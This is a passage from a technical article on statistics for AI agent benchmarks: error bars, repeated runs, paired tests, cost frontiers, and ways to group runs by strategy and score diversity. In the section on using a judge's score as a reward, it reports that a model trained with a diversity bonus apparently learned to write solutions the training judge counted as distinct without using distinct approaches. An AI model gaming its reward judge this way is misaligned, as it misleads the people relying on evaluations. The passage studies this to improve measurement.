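The formula fails for very high or low scores on small benchmarks. For an agent that solves 50 of 50 tasks, it gives an error of zero, which is wrong. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, has a lower limit of about 93% here.

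The formula also assumes that tasks are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified has many tasks from the same project, and an agent that understands Django will tend to do well on all the Django tasks. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for related tasks. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

### What repeated runs add

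Running every task several times reduces the error, but less than new tasks would. If an agent makes $n$ runs at each of $M$ tasks, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right).$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, and $v$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeated runs reduce only the second term. Agent C gets the same result on every run of a task, so that term is zero and repeated runs add nothing. For agent D, $\tau^2$ is zero, so an extra run is worth as much as an extra task.

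Miller works through a middle case, in which the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. This assumption gives the following 95% intervals.

| Runs per task | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| 4 | ±9.8 | ±4.9 |
| 20 | ±8.4 | ±4.2 |
| Unlimited | ±8.0 | ±4.0 |

A tester limited to 200 runs would therefore do better to run 200 tasks once each than 50 tasks four times each, as long as 200 good tasks exist. Estimating pass^k, however, requires repeated runs of the same task.

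The worst mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. To avoid this, a tester can average the runs on each task and divide the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks. The same method works for pass@k and pass^k.

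Sometimes a tester only needs to know how an agent does on a particular set of tasks, for example to check whether a change to the scaffold raised its score. Differences between tasks then don't add to the error, and the tester can make the error as small as they like by running the agent enough times. One run is rarely enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same scaffold and settings. In a separate study, Mehta found that single runs ranked models wrongly 29.3% of the time.

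Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero doesn't eliminate differences between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found them, partly because the software that runs a model isn't perfectly repeatable. Lowering the temperature also changed what they were measuring, since one model's success rate dropped from 31% to 20%.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a tester should compare their scores task by task. This *paired* comparison removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others for both agents. If $d_i$ is the difference between the agents' scores on task $i$, the standard error of the average difference over $M$ tasks is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{M}$.

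Suppose one agent solves 35 of 50 tasks and another solves 30 of the same 50 tasks. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 10-point difference has an interval of about ±19 points. If the agents' results differ on only nine tasks, with the first agent solving seven of them and the second solving two, the paired interval is about ±11 points, which is much narrower but still includes zero.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the agents got different results and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Counting both directions, a split of 7 to 2 or worse happens 18% of the time and 5 to 0 happens 6% of the time, so an agent needs to win at least 6 to 0 to pass the usual 5% threshold. On a benchmark of $M$ tasks with one run each, no gap smaller than $6/M$ can therefore be significant. *Beyond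 Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) calculates this limit for seven benchmarks. It is 12 points on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 2 points on USACO's 307 programming-contest problems.

Testers who compare many agents should correct for the number of comparisons. Thirty-four agents form 561 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would still label up to about 28 pairs as different. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, makes this correction and calculates clustered standard errors.

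### Choosing the numbers of tasks and runs

The tester should start with the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, using the 5% threshold:

$$M = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{v_1 + v_2}{n}\right).$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two agents, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are each agent's variance between runs, averaged over tasks. A small pilot with several runs per task is enough to estimate all three. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks even with no variation between runs. With one run per task and typical variation, it would take about 3,900.

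Few agent benchmarks are that large, so testers usually have to work out what difference they can detect with the tasks they have. Miller calculates that with 198 tasks, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Neither number of runs is enough to show that a 2-point gain would carry over to new tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks requires about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gain requires 36.

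Some methods improve an agent's scaffold automatically, and restarting the process can produce a better or worse agent. Comparing these methods therefore requires repeating the whole process, because testing one finished agent many times doesn't capture that variation. According to *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), telling two such methods apart on ALFWorld takes 19 independent repetitions of each if the true gap is 3.4 points, the median gap reported in nine papers, and 152 if it is 1.2 points.

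### Turn limits and token budgets

A ranking can depend on how many turns the agents get. In MINT, Claude 2 beat Claude Instant with one turn but lost to it with five. On 586 tasks, an unpaired interval for the difference is about ±5 or 6 points, so the reversal is probably real. The gaps at two and three turns are only about 3 points, too small to show exactly when Claude Instant overtakes Claude 2.

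Wang and colleagues ran the agents again for each turn limit, which takes a lot of compute. *OfficeTown* (2026) instead reads the scores off longer runs, counting a run as zero until the turn at which it ended. This requires no extra runs, but it doesn't show how agents behave when they know the limit is short. An agent that knows it has only three turns may hurry to submit an answer, whereas the same agent with 200 turns may still be exploring at turn three. Scores read off longer runs will therefore tend to underestimate agents that can adapt to a tight limit.

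A limit on *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, can also change which agent scores highest. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had 5 million tokens to produce a cheap program that could do a large job. Many runs hit the limit, and some agents did substantially better without it. Another agent stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left because it mistook a job with millions of items for one with 49. A score under a token limit therefore partly measures how well the agent manages its tokens. Testers should report how many runs the limit stopped and, if it stopped many, try a higher one.

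Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models at three settings on 161 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 rose from 32.3% at the lowest setting to 55.9% at the highest, while GPT-5.4's rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, so the gap between them shrank from about 26 points to 4. But *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often solved a task at a lower setting and failed it at a higher one. Some of those failures must be due to chance, since an unreliable agent run twice at the same setting would also fail some tasks the second time that it had solved the first.

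### Accuracy at equal cost

Turns are a poor measure of cost, because one agent may use far more tokens per turn than another. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent evaluations should control for cost. A common way is to plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that no cheaper agent matches or beats on accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues mark these agents on their leaderboard, HAL.

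The frontier should be reported with error bars too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of HAL's runs from token counts and a single price list, because the published costs may reflect providers' prices at different times. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78, and another that cost $34.16 solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate. Across seven benchmarks, the same was true in 27 of 35 comparisons between an agent on the frontier and the next more expensive one. The cheaper agents may still be less accurate, so a buyer who expects to use an agent on thousands of tasks should pay for a larger test before choosing.

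The cheaper agent costs about $0.71 per task and the other $3.56, so a buyer could run the cheaper one five times for the price of one run of the other. If the buyer has a reliable checker, the fair comparison is the cheaper agent's pass@5 against the expensive agent's success rate. Without one, the four extra runs may add little. Even with a perfect checker, retries don't always make up for a weaker model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one run and 52.9% with five, while Devstral-2, a larger model in a different scaffold, solved 63.5% with one.

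Testing every agent on every task can be expensive. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a cheaper method called *successive halving*, in which the tester spends a little on each agent, drops the worse half and spends more on the rest. On SWE-bench, the method cost 6.6% as much as the full evaluation and usually found an affordable agent that they couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. That target is easy to meet when the benchmark has only 48 tasks, and the simulation assumed that the tester knew the cost of each run in advance. The method saved less when they removed that assumption or required it to find the single best agent.

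## Deciding when two successful runs used different strategies

Accuracy counts every successful run the same way, but measuring strategy diversity requires deciding which successful runs used the same strategy, and the result depends heavily on that decision. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Ten samples produced only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. The replies presumably differed in wording, so comparing their text would have shown variety.

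The spray-bottle chore has the same problem. Agent A succeeded in six of its eight runs, and there are at least three reasonable ways to group those six by strategy.

| Runs are the same if they share | Groups |
|---|---|
| The places searched, in order | 3 toilet; 2 countertop, then toilet; 1 countertop, then dresser |
| The place the bottle came from | 5 toilet; 1 dresser |
| The number of actions of each type | 3 with two moves; 3 with three moves |

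None of these is wrong, and the choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester should look at where the bottle came from to learn whether the agent can succeed without the one by the toilet, and at the route to learn about its search habits.

### Rules for grouping runs

The simplest rule is to count two runs as different strategies whenever their *exact action sequences* differ. This needs no judgment, but it separates runs for trivial reasons. If agent A put the bottle in a different cabinet each time, its six successes would count as six strategies. The rule also favors inefficient agents, because every wasted action makes a run look new.

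A tester can reduce this problem by removing incidental steps before comparing runs. Ko and colleagues did this in BabyAI, where an agent moves around a grid by turning and stepping forward. They deleted turns that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, or four turns in the same direction. In BabaIsAI, a puzzle game, they deleted moves that changed nothing and pairs of moves that undid each other. But a deleted step may have had a purpose, such as when an agent turns left and then back to look around.

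One rule for the simulated store WebShop defines a strategy by the item bought, the options chosen and the route through the site. Two runs that searched for a "blue coated" and a "blue-coated" end table, then followed the same route to the same purchase, count as one strategy. Two other runs bought the same item but count as two strategies, because in one the agent opened a product page before refining its search, and in the other it looked at further pages of results first. An agent that buys three different tables by the same route also gets credit for three strategies, which a tester interested in how agents search might not want.

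Another option is to compare *chosen features* of each run. Fu and colleagues tried two in ALFWorld: the share of actions of each of 15 types, such as opening or cleaning, and the share of moves to each location. It is easy to see what such a rule measures, but the rule discards a lot of information. For example, an agent that visits the countertop and then the dresser gets the same location figures as one that visits them in the opposite order.

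*Text distance* and *embedding distance* don't require a rule for each task. Text distance measures how few words or phrases two runs share. Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces from the runs' text, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. To group runs by either distance, the tester has to choose a cut-off, and the results can be inconsistent. Run 1 may be close to run 2, and run 2 to run 3, while runs 1 and 3 are too far apart to share a group.

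A distance measure can also count differences in presentation as differences in method. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Two solutions may both use the quadratic formula but show different amounts of algebra, while a third factors the expression into $(x-2)(x-3)$. Only the third uses a different method, but a distance measure may also classify the first two as different from each other.

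For programming tasks, a tester can compare program structure, for example with a graph of which statements affect which others, which stays the same when variables are renamed. A tester can also label the methods that each program uses. For *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) collected 7,623 pairs of correct human-written programs, using language models to select pairs with different algorithms. A model then labeled each program's general approach, techniques and data structures. The general approach differed in 43% of the pairs, the technique in another 26%, and only the data structure in 22%. The remaining 9% had identical labels. A tester who required a different general approach would therefore count more than half of these pairs as using the same strategy.

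When an agent repairs software, the tester must also decide whether "strategy" means the final patch or how the agent found it. Two agents can write the same patch, one after running the failing test and the other after reading the project's documentation.

Finally, a *judge model* can read the successful runs and group them by approach. This is the most flexible option, but the groupings depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore minor differences in wording or calculation. Hu and colleagues instruct theirs to separate solutions only if the overall strategies are completely distinct. Different judges can also produce different results from the same instructions. Jangra and Muresan gave six models 100 pairs of programs and found that the models largely agreed on which pairs were more alike, but differed on how dissimilar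 two programs had to be to count as distinct.

### Approach and phrasing in mathematics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether common diversity measures detect a new approach or only new wording. They studied written solutions to mathematics problems, not runs with tools, but most of the difficulties also arise with agents. Under their definition, two correct solutions use different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

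- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as treating a figure with coordinates or with classical geometry

To test whether people could apply this definition, two people labeled 80 pairs of model-written solutions as the same approach or different approaches. The pairs came from 20 problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with four pairs per problem. The two labelers agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, and on 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

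The researchers chose equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs. If the labelers also used the two labels equally often, they would agree on half the pairs by chance, and their actual agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. In the studies of answer grading described earlier, kappa between two people was 0.80 or higher. People seem to find it harder to agree on whether two solutions use the same approach than on whether an answer is correct.

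After settling the labelers' disagreements themselves, Lee and colleagues compared the final labels with the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-5.2, which matched 85% of them. The average labeler did slightly better, at 90%, because two people agreed on 80% of the pairs, and when they disagreed on the yes-or-no question, the final label always matched one of them. Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% as comparable to the 80% agreement between people, but that 80% measures how often two people matched each other, not how often they matched the final label.

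The judge was much better on clear cases. It missed only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both people had agreed. Since it scored 85% overall, it must have matched the final label on 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, tested as a second judge, had the same overall score but matched 57 of the clear pairs and 11 of the disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few to rank the judges, but the choice of judge clearly affects the result on borderline cases.

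In early trials, the judge created too many groups, separating solutions that used the same idea because one had different notation or an extra check at the end. In the final prompt, the researchers list such differences and tell the judge to merge groups when in doubt. They developed the prompt on other problems, so the 85% figure comes from 80 labeled pairs that they hadn't used for tuning.

### Why common measures miss a change of approach

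Lee and colleagues trace the failures of text and embedding distance to two causes. One is *shared scaffolding*, the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, routine setup and the format of the answer. (The term is unrelated to an agent's scaffold.) The median word overlap between solutions to the same problem was about 61%, and both kinds of distance were much worse at distinguishing approaches on problems above that median.

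The other cause is *paraphrase*. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. After these small changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches.

Agents' trajectories have both problems. In the spray-bottle chore, every successful run ends with the agent taking the bottle to the cabinet, opening it and putting the bottle inside. The written reasoning can differ in every run, even when the actions are identical. A distance calculated from the whole trajectory may therefore depend mostly on how the reasoning is worded and hardly at all on where the agent searched.

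The researchers also tested whether the measures could detect one additional approach. Each comparison used two sets of four correct solutions, and one set contained one more approach than the other, according to the judge. A measure was right if it rated the set with more approaches as more diverse. The measures were two measures of word overlap, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and the method from *Reasoning Path Divergence*, which splits solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. All of them distinguished one approach from two reasonably well, but they did much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. The pattern was the same on harder olympiad problems and with other embedding models.

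Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs. When the set goes from one approach to two, with two solutions each, four of the six pairs become different-approach pairs. Each further approach adds only one more, and a noisy measure will miss this smaller change more often. The drop still matters in practice, because a tester comparing two agents that both vary their strategies needs to detect such small differences.

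### Counting approaches with cov@N

Lee and colleagues define *cov@N* as the expected number of distinct approaches among $N$ correct solutions to a problem. Suppose there are $M$ correct solutions, which the judge sorts into $K$ groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_K$. Then

$$\text{cov@}N = K - (q_1 + \dots + q_K), \qquad q_j = \binom{M-n_j}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

Here $q_j$ is the chance that a random draw of $N$ solutions includes none from group $j$, so the formula subtracts the expected number of missed groups from the total number of groups. The reasoning is the same as for pass@k, except that the calculation uses only successful runs.

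Grouping agent A's six successes by route gives groups of 3, 2 and 1, so cov@2 is $3 - (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.67) = 1.73$. Grouping the same runs by where the bottle came from gives a cov@2 of 1.33, and grouping them by types of action gives 1.6.

The researchers used cov@16 to study how reinforcement learning affects the range of approaches a model uses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a standard method that rewards correct answers. Its pass@1 on olympiad problems rose from 15.19% to 27.81%. On a separate set of problems known to have several solutions, its cov@16 fell from 2.302 to 1.786, which means that 16 correct solutions contained on average about half an approach fewer than before.

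This decline is convincing because it also appeared when the researchers used a 7B model (from 1.956 to 1.761), had Claude group the solutions (from 2.129 to 1.791), and repeated the 3B training with three random seeds. However, they measured coverage only on problems that every version of the 3B model had solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the decline may be different on harder problems. The 3B model's pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4% while coverage fell, so a rise in pass@k doesn't show that a model has learned more ways to solve a problem.

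Some training methods try to prevent this loss by also rewarding varied text, equations or embeddings. Lee and colleagues tested three of these methods, and none reliably kept more approaches than ordinary training. One, DIVER, made the text more varied as training continued, but 81% of that gain came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

### When the judge's score becomes a reward

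If text is the wrong thing to reward, training can reward the judge's verdict instead. Lee and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, group the correct solutions during training. Each correct solution in a group of size $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so rarer approaches received larger bonuses. They then measured cov@16 with both this judge and GPT-5.2, which they had not used in training.

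| 3B model | Qwen, the training judge | GPT-5.2, the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Also rewarded for rare approaches | 1.657 | 1.426 |

GPT-5.2 identified fewer approaches in solutions from the model trained with the bonus than in solutions from the one trained without it. Two other formulas for the bonus gave similar results, 1.499 and 1.492. GPT-5.2 had originally identified more approaches than Qwen, but after training with the bonus it identified fewer than Qwen. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write solutions that Qwen would classify as different, without using different approaches. This reversal between the judges supports their conclusion, but people would have to label the trained model's solutions to confirm it. The experiment covered only one small model.

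Hu and colleagues used a similar reward and got better results. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with larger models from the same families as judges. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7B model's average pass@k for $k$ up to 64 was 0.160, compared with 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.131 before either kind of training. They also listed the methods in published human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked how many appeared in 32 model samples. The trained model covered more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the original model found two.

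Comparing the solutions with known human methods is a better test than reusing the training judge. But the evidence is weak, because all four differences would favor the same model 12.5% of the time even if the two models were equally good. The comparison also leaves out the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, judges and training methods, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. Regardless, a tester shouldn't measure diversity with the same judge that helped train the agent.

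### A procedure for interactive tasks

In an interactive task, the environment's log records exactly what the agent did, so a short program can often group the runs by strategy. The tester still has to choose the grouping rule and check that people would group the runs similarly.

1. Write the rule before seeing any results. For the spray-bottle chore, it could be: "Two successful runs used the same strategy if the agent searched the same kinds of place in the same order before it picked up the bottle." State what the rule ignores, such as the written reasoning, failed commands and the choice of cabinet.
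2. Try the rule on runs from an agent that isn't part of the comparison. This will reveal cases that the rule doesn't cover, such as an agent that returns to a place it has already searched. Settle these cases, then stop changing the rule.
3. Have two people label a sample of pairs as the same strategy or different strategies. They shouldn't know which agents produced the runs or how the rule grouped them. Include plenty of both kinds of pair, and some pairs from every type of task.
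4. Report how often the two people agreed with each other and how often the rule agreed with them. Give kappa as well as the percentage, and separate figures for each type of task.
5. Group all the runs again with a second reasonable rule, and report both results.

The sample in step 3 should be larger than it might seem, because an agreement rate of 80% on 80 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the pairs are unrelated. If a judge model does the grouping, the tester should also reword the reasoning in some runs without changing the actions, and check whether the judge still puts those runs in the same groups.

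The tasks must also allow more than one strategy. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a fairly small model could carry out. Only 9 of the 1,319 problems (0.7%) in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, qualified, compared with 49% of those in OlympiadBench. A low diversity score on a test like GSM8K would mostly reflect how few strategies its questions allow.

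Changing the rule for what counts as a different strategy can reverse which of two agents ranks as more diverse. Fu and colleagues trained one ALFWorld agent to vary its types of action and another to vary the locations it visited. The action-trained agent was more diverse when measured by types of action (0.078 against 0.060) but less diverse when measured by locations (0.100 against 0.132). If two rules give different rankings, the tester should say which one they chose in advance and what kind of variety each one measures.

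## Computing a strategy diversity score

After grouping the successful runs by strategy, a tester can compute a diversity score from the group sizes. Grouped by route, agent A's six successes at the spray-bottle chore form groups of three, two and one, while agent B's eight form a single group. Most scores rank A above B, but the scores differ in how much credit they give for rare strategies, for runs that are partly alike, and for succeeding more often.

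### Counting strategies

Ko and colleagues use a score called *effective strategy diversity* (ESD). If an agent uses $U$ distinct successful strategies in $K$ valid runs, then

$$\text{ESD} = \frac{U}{K}.$$

Agent A used three strategies in eight runs, so its ESD is $3/8 = 0.375$. Agent B's is $1/8 = 0.125$. Failed runs count toward $K$, including those that ran out of steps. Ko and colleagues exclude only runs with a system failure or missing model output, and replace them with new runs.

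ESD ignores how often the agent uses each strategy. If A's successes had split four, one and one, its ESD would be the same. A second score, H-ESD, corrects this by using *entropy*, which measures how hard it is to predict the strategy of a randomly chosen success. If a share $p_j$ of the successes uses strategy $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad \text{H-ESD} = \frac{2^H}{K}.$$

Agent A's shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which give an entropy of $0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459$ bits. The *effective number* of strategies is $2^{1.459} = 2.75$, meaning that A's successes are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 2.75 strategies. Dividing this by the eight runs gives an H-ESD of 0.344. If A's successes had been split four, one and one, its H-ESD would be 0.298. Agent B has an entropy of zero and an effective number of 1, so its H-ESD is 0.125, the same as its ESD.

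Ecologists use the effective number to measure species diversity. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare groups. For agent A, the Hill number of order 0 is 3, because it counts every strategy equally. The number of order 1 is the 2.75 above, and the number of order 2, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, is 2.57. Testers should state which order they report.

### Scores based on similarity

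Counting groups treats any two strategies as completely different. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, extends the effective number to runs that are partly alike. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical runs, and fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of runs.
2. Divide the matrix by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. With a suitable similarity function, they are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
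3. Calculate the effective number from these shares:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Suppose two of agent A's successes have similarity 1 if they use the same strategy and 0 otherwise. The matrix then has three separate blocks of ones, and each block of $m$ runs contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, $m/6$. These eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the same as A's shares, so the Vendi score is also 2.75.

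A's Vendi score falls to 2.31 if the tester measures similarity by giving half a point for starting the search in the same place and half for taking the bottle from the same place. Under this measure, going straight to the toilet has a similarity of 0.5 to checking the countertop first and then taking the bottle from the toilet.

Partial similarity can also inflate the score. If 50 runs use the same strategy but differences in wording lower the similarity of every pair to 0.9, the Vendi score is about 2.0. With 25 such runs, it is about 1.9. A Vendi score calculated from text similarity is therefore not a count of strategies, and it can rise just because there are more runs.

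*Average pairwise distance* is simpler. For $n$ successes it is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between runs $i$ and $j$. If the distance is 1 between strategies and 0 within them, $D$ is the chance that two randomly chosen successes use different strategies. That is true of 11 of agent A's 15 pairs, so A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.

Fu, Cao and colleagues instead calculated the distance between each pair of runs from the share of moves that each run made to each location. Seven of their first agent's eight runs divided their moves equally among the countertop, dresser and cabinet, and the eighth replaced the dresser with the toilet. The distance between these two patterns is 0.47. Only the 7 pairs that include the eighth run differ, so the average over all 28 pairs is 0.118. Their second agent, which had three routes, scored 0.318. Agent A would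 score 0.37 on this scale, compared with 0.73 when every change of strategy counts as 1.

Average distance becomes less sensitive as the number of strategies grows. When many runs are spread evenly over two strategies, it is about 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with four strategies and only 0.875 with eight, whereas the Vendi score doubles each time.

The average distance between runs can even fall when an agent adds a strategy. Suppose two of an agent's four runs use one strategy, the other two use another, and the two strategies are a distance of 1 apart. The average is 0.67. If one run switches to a new strategy halfway between them, the average falls to 0.58. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) shows that average distance can violate the rule that replacing a duplicate with something new should raise the score. The Vendi score breaks another reasonable rule, that the score should rise when one pair becomes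 less alike and nothing else changes. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives an example of this, and another in which both the average distance and the Vendi score fall after one of two duplicates becomes different from the other. Sorting runs into distinct strategies first avoids the problem with duplicates, because both scores then rise whenever a new strategy replaces a repeated one.

The last score is the *determinant* of the similarity matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the runs are completely dissimilar and 0 if any two are identical. Agents A and B both repeat strategies, so they score 0.

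To avoid this, Fu, Cao and colleagues add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry and take the $n$th root of the determinant, where $n$ is the number of successes. With similarities of 0 and 1, A scores 0.0135 and B scores 0.0004. These scores are largely determined by the added constant: A's score is about 33 times B's, but it would be about 185 times B's if the constant were 0.000001. An agent with only one strategy also scores higher if it succeeds less often. With four successes instead of eight, B's score would more than triple. The determinant is therefore a poor choice for runs that a tester has already sorted into strategies.

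The table also includes cov@N, the number of strategies expected in $N$ successes drawn without replacement.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| H-ESD | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| Vendi score | 2.75 | 1 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.73 | 0 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 |
| cov@2 | 1.73 | 1 |
| cov@4 | 2.60 | 1 |

For cov@4, there are 15 ways to draw four of A's six successes. One of these draws misses the strategy with two runs, five miss the strategy with one run, and none misses the strategy with three. The expected number of strategies is therefore $3 - 1/15 - 5/15 = 2.60$. With these distances, cov@2 equals 1 plus the average pairwise distance.

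### Choices that change the score

If a tester counts failed runs as strategies, an agent that fails in eight different ways gets a perfect ESD. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, make a similar objection to measuring a model's diversity by the entropy of all its outputs, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. They define a version that includes only correct outputs. If $Z$ is the chance of a correct output and $H$ is the entropy among the correct ones, it equals

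$$H_{\text{eff}} = Z H - Z \log Z.$$

As they point out, this still mixes accuracy with diversity. Applied to strategies, it gives 0 bits to an agent that always succeeds with one strategy, but 0.5 bits to an agent that uses the same strategy and fails half the time. To measure how varied the successes are, a tester should calculate $H$ separately.

Another choice is whether to divide by all runs or only by successes. Dividing by successes would raise agent A's ESD from 0.375 to 0.5, but it would give a perfect score to an agent that succeeded once in eight runs. Ko and colleagues divide by all valid runs so that an agent must both succeed and vary its strategies to score well. Even so, an agent that fails more often can score as well or better. Fu, Cao and colleagues' second agent succeeded in all eight runs, using one route four times, another three times and a third once. Its ESD is 0.375,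 the same as A's, and its H-ESD is 0.331, slightly lower than A's, even though A failed twice.

ESD also depends on the number of runs. An agent that always uses one strategy scores 0.125 over eight runs and 0.05 over 20, so testers should compare only scores from the same number of runs.

Because ESD can't exceed the success rate in the same runs, a very fine grouping rule can make it almost a second measure of accuracy. This seems to have happened on one task in BabyAI, the grid world, that requires the agent to open something. Ko and colleagues tested eight versions of a model, and each version's ESD was within 0.08 of its success rate, so nearly every success must have counted as a new strategy. On a task that only required going to an object, one version succeeded 90% of the time but had an ESD of 0.27 and an H-ESD of 0.14. Over 20 runs, that ESD means about five strategies, and that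 H-ESD means an effective number of fewer than three.

Temperature affects diversity too. When Ko and colleagues raised one model's temperature from 0 to 1.5, its ESD across three benchmarks rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The success rate was 60% at temperature 0, 68% at 0.6 and 67% at 1.5, which gives little support to their claim that success fell as diversity rose. The ESD at temperature 0 is surprisingly high. Over 20 runs, an agent that repeated itself exactly would score at most 0.05, so if they used 20 runs here too, something other than temperature must have varied between runs.

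### Comparing equal numbers of successes

A more accurate agent can look more diverse simply because it has more successes. Suppose agents E and F both choose among three strategies, and their successes use them with the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In eight runs, E succeeds every time and F succeeds four times. The expected number of different strategies in $N$ successes is

$$3 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^N - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^N.$$

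That is 2.72 for E and 2.26 for F, although their successes are equally varied. Dividing by the number of runs still gives E the higher score, with an average ESD of 0.34 against 0.28 for F. Dividing by the number of successes gives F the higher score, with 0.56 against 0.34 for E. The solution is to draw four of E's successes at random, count their strategies, and average over many draws. The expected number for E is then also 2.26.

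Fu, Lin and colleagues used this correction to compare two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by different methods. Each version wrote 32 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The researchers kept the 441 problems that each version had solved at least eight times. For each problem, they drew eight correct solutions per version and averaged the results over 10,000 draws.

To group the solutions, the researchers removed the final answers and clustered the remaining reasoning by embedding distance. Two people had labeled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same or different strategies, without knowing which version produced them, and their labels agreed well (kappa = 0.82). The researchers fixed the clustering cut-off before they compared the versions.

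| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Different strategies in eight solutions | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share using the most common strategy | 68% | 61% |

The difference in the number of strategies was 0.37 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50). It was 0.31 with another embedding model and 0.34 for solutions of similar length. This is good evidence of a real difference in how the solutions cluster, though embeddings can miss finer differences in approach. The two versions were almost equally accurate on this benchmark (84.8% and 85.5%), so unequal numbers of successes would probably have had little effect. Correcting for them matters more when accuracy differs widely.

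It also restricts the comparison to problems that both agents solve fairly often, and their strategies may differ more on the others. The number of successes drawn can change the ranking. Suppose one agent's eight successes are split evenly between two strategies, while another's are split six, one and one. The first agent has the higher cov@2 (1.57 against 1.46), but the second is slightly ahead on cov@4 (2.00 against 1.97) and clearly ahead when all eight successes are counted. Testers should therefore report the score for several values of $N$.

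### Error bars for diversity

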